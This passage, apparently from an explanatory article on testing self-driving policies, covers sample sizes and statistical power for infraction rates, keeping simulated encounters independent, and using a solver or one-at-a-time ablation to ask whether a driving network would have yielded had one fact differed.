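The full plan covers four rules, three arrival patterns, three versions of the signs and three kinds of partner. That makes 108 combinations, or 32,400 encounters at 300 each. At 20 seconds per encounter, this is 180 hours of simulated driving, which is very little for a simulator that runs 42 years of driving in an hour. Watching the recordings is the slow part, and it limited Sisask and colleagues to testing one of their two models. With so many combinations, some will show no infractions by luck. If the true infraction rate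 were 1% in every combination, about five of the 108 would still show none.

Comparing two drivers takes more data than testing one. A team needs roughly 2,300 encounters for each driver to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

The encounters also have to be independent. In a simulator without randomness, a policy that always takes its highest-rated action does the same thing every time, so 300 runs from one starting position amount to a single encounter. Positions, speeds and arrival times therefore have to vary a little within each combination. Separate training runs can also settle on different conventions, so one network passing the test doesn't show that another trained with the same method would pass.

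### Asking about a single decision

After a crash or an infraction in the tests, the team will want to know whether the driver would have waited if one thing had been different. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* mainly addresses such questions. An investigator describes the situation and changes one fact or leaves it open. Its software translates the driver's decision program into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values of the open inputs that would have led to a different decision.

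For right of way, the team might first ask whether the driver would have waited if the flag had been 1 and everything else the same. If not, the driver wasn't using the flag in that situation. A broader question is whether the driver would enter despite the flag at some speed of the other car between 0 and 15 metres per second. If the solver finds such a speed, the team can add that case to training. If it proves that there is none, the proof covers every speed in the range, which no number of test drives could do.

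Such an answer covers only one decision, not how the other cars would have responded, so the team still has to run the changed scene in the simulator. The search also becomes harder as the program grows, and may not be feasible for a network with millions of weights. A rougher check works for a network of any size. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the vehicles around the Gigaflow driver one at a time and measured how much its action probabilities changed. A team could similarly change one flag at a time at thousands of recorded moments to find the situations in which the driver ignores the flags.
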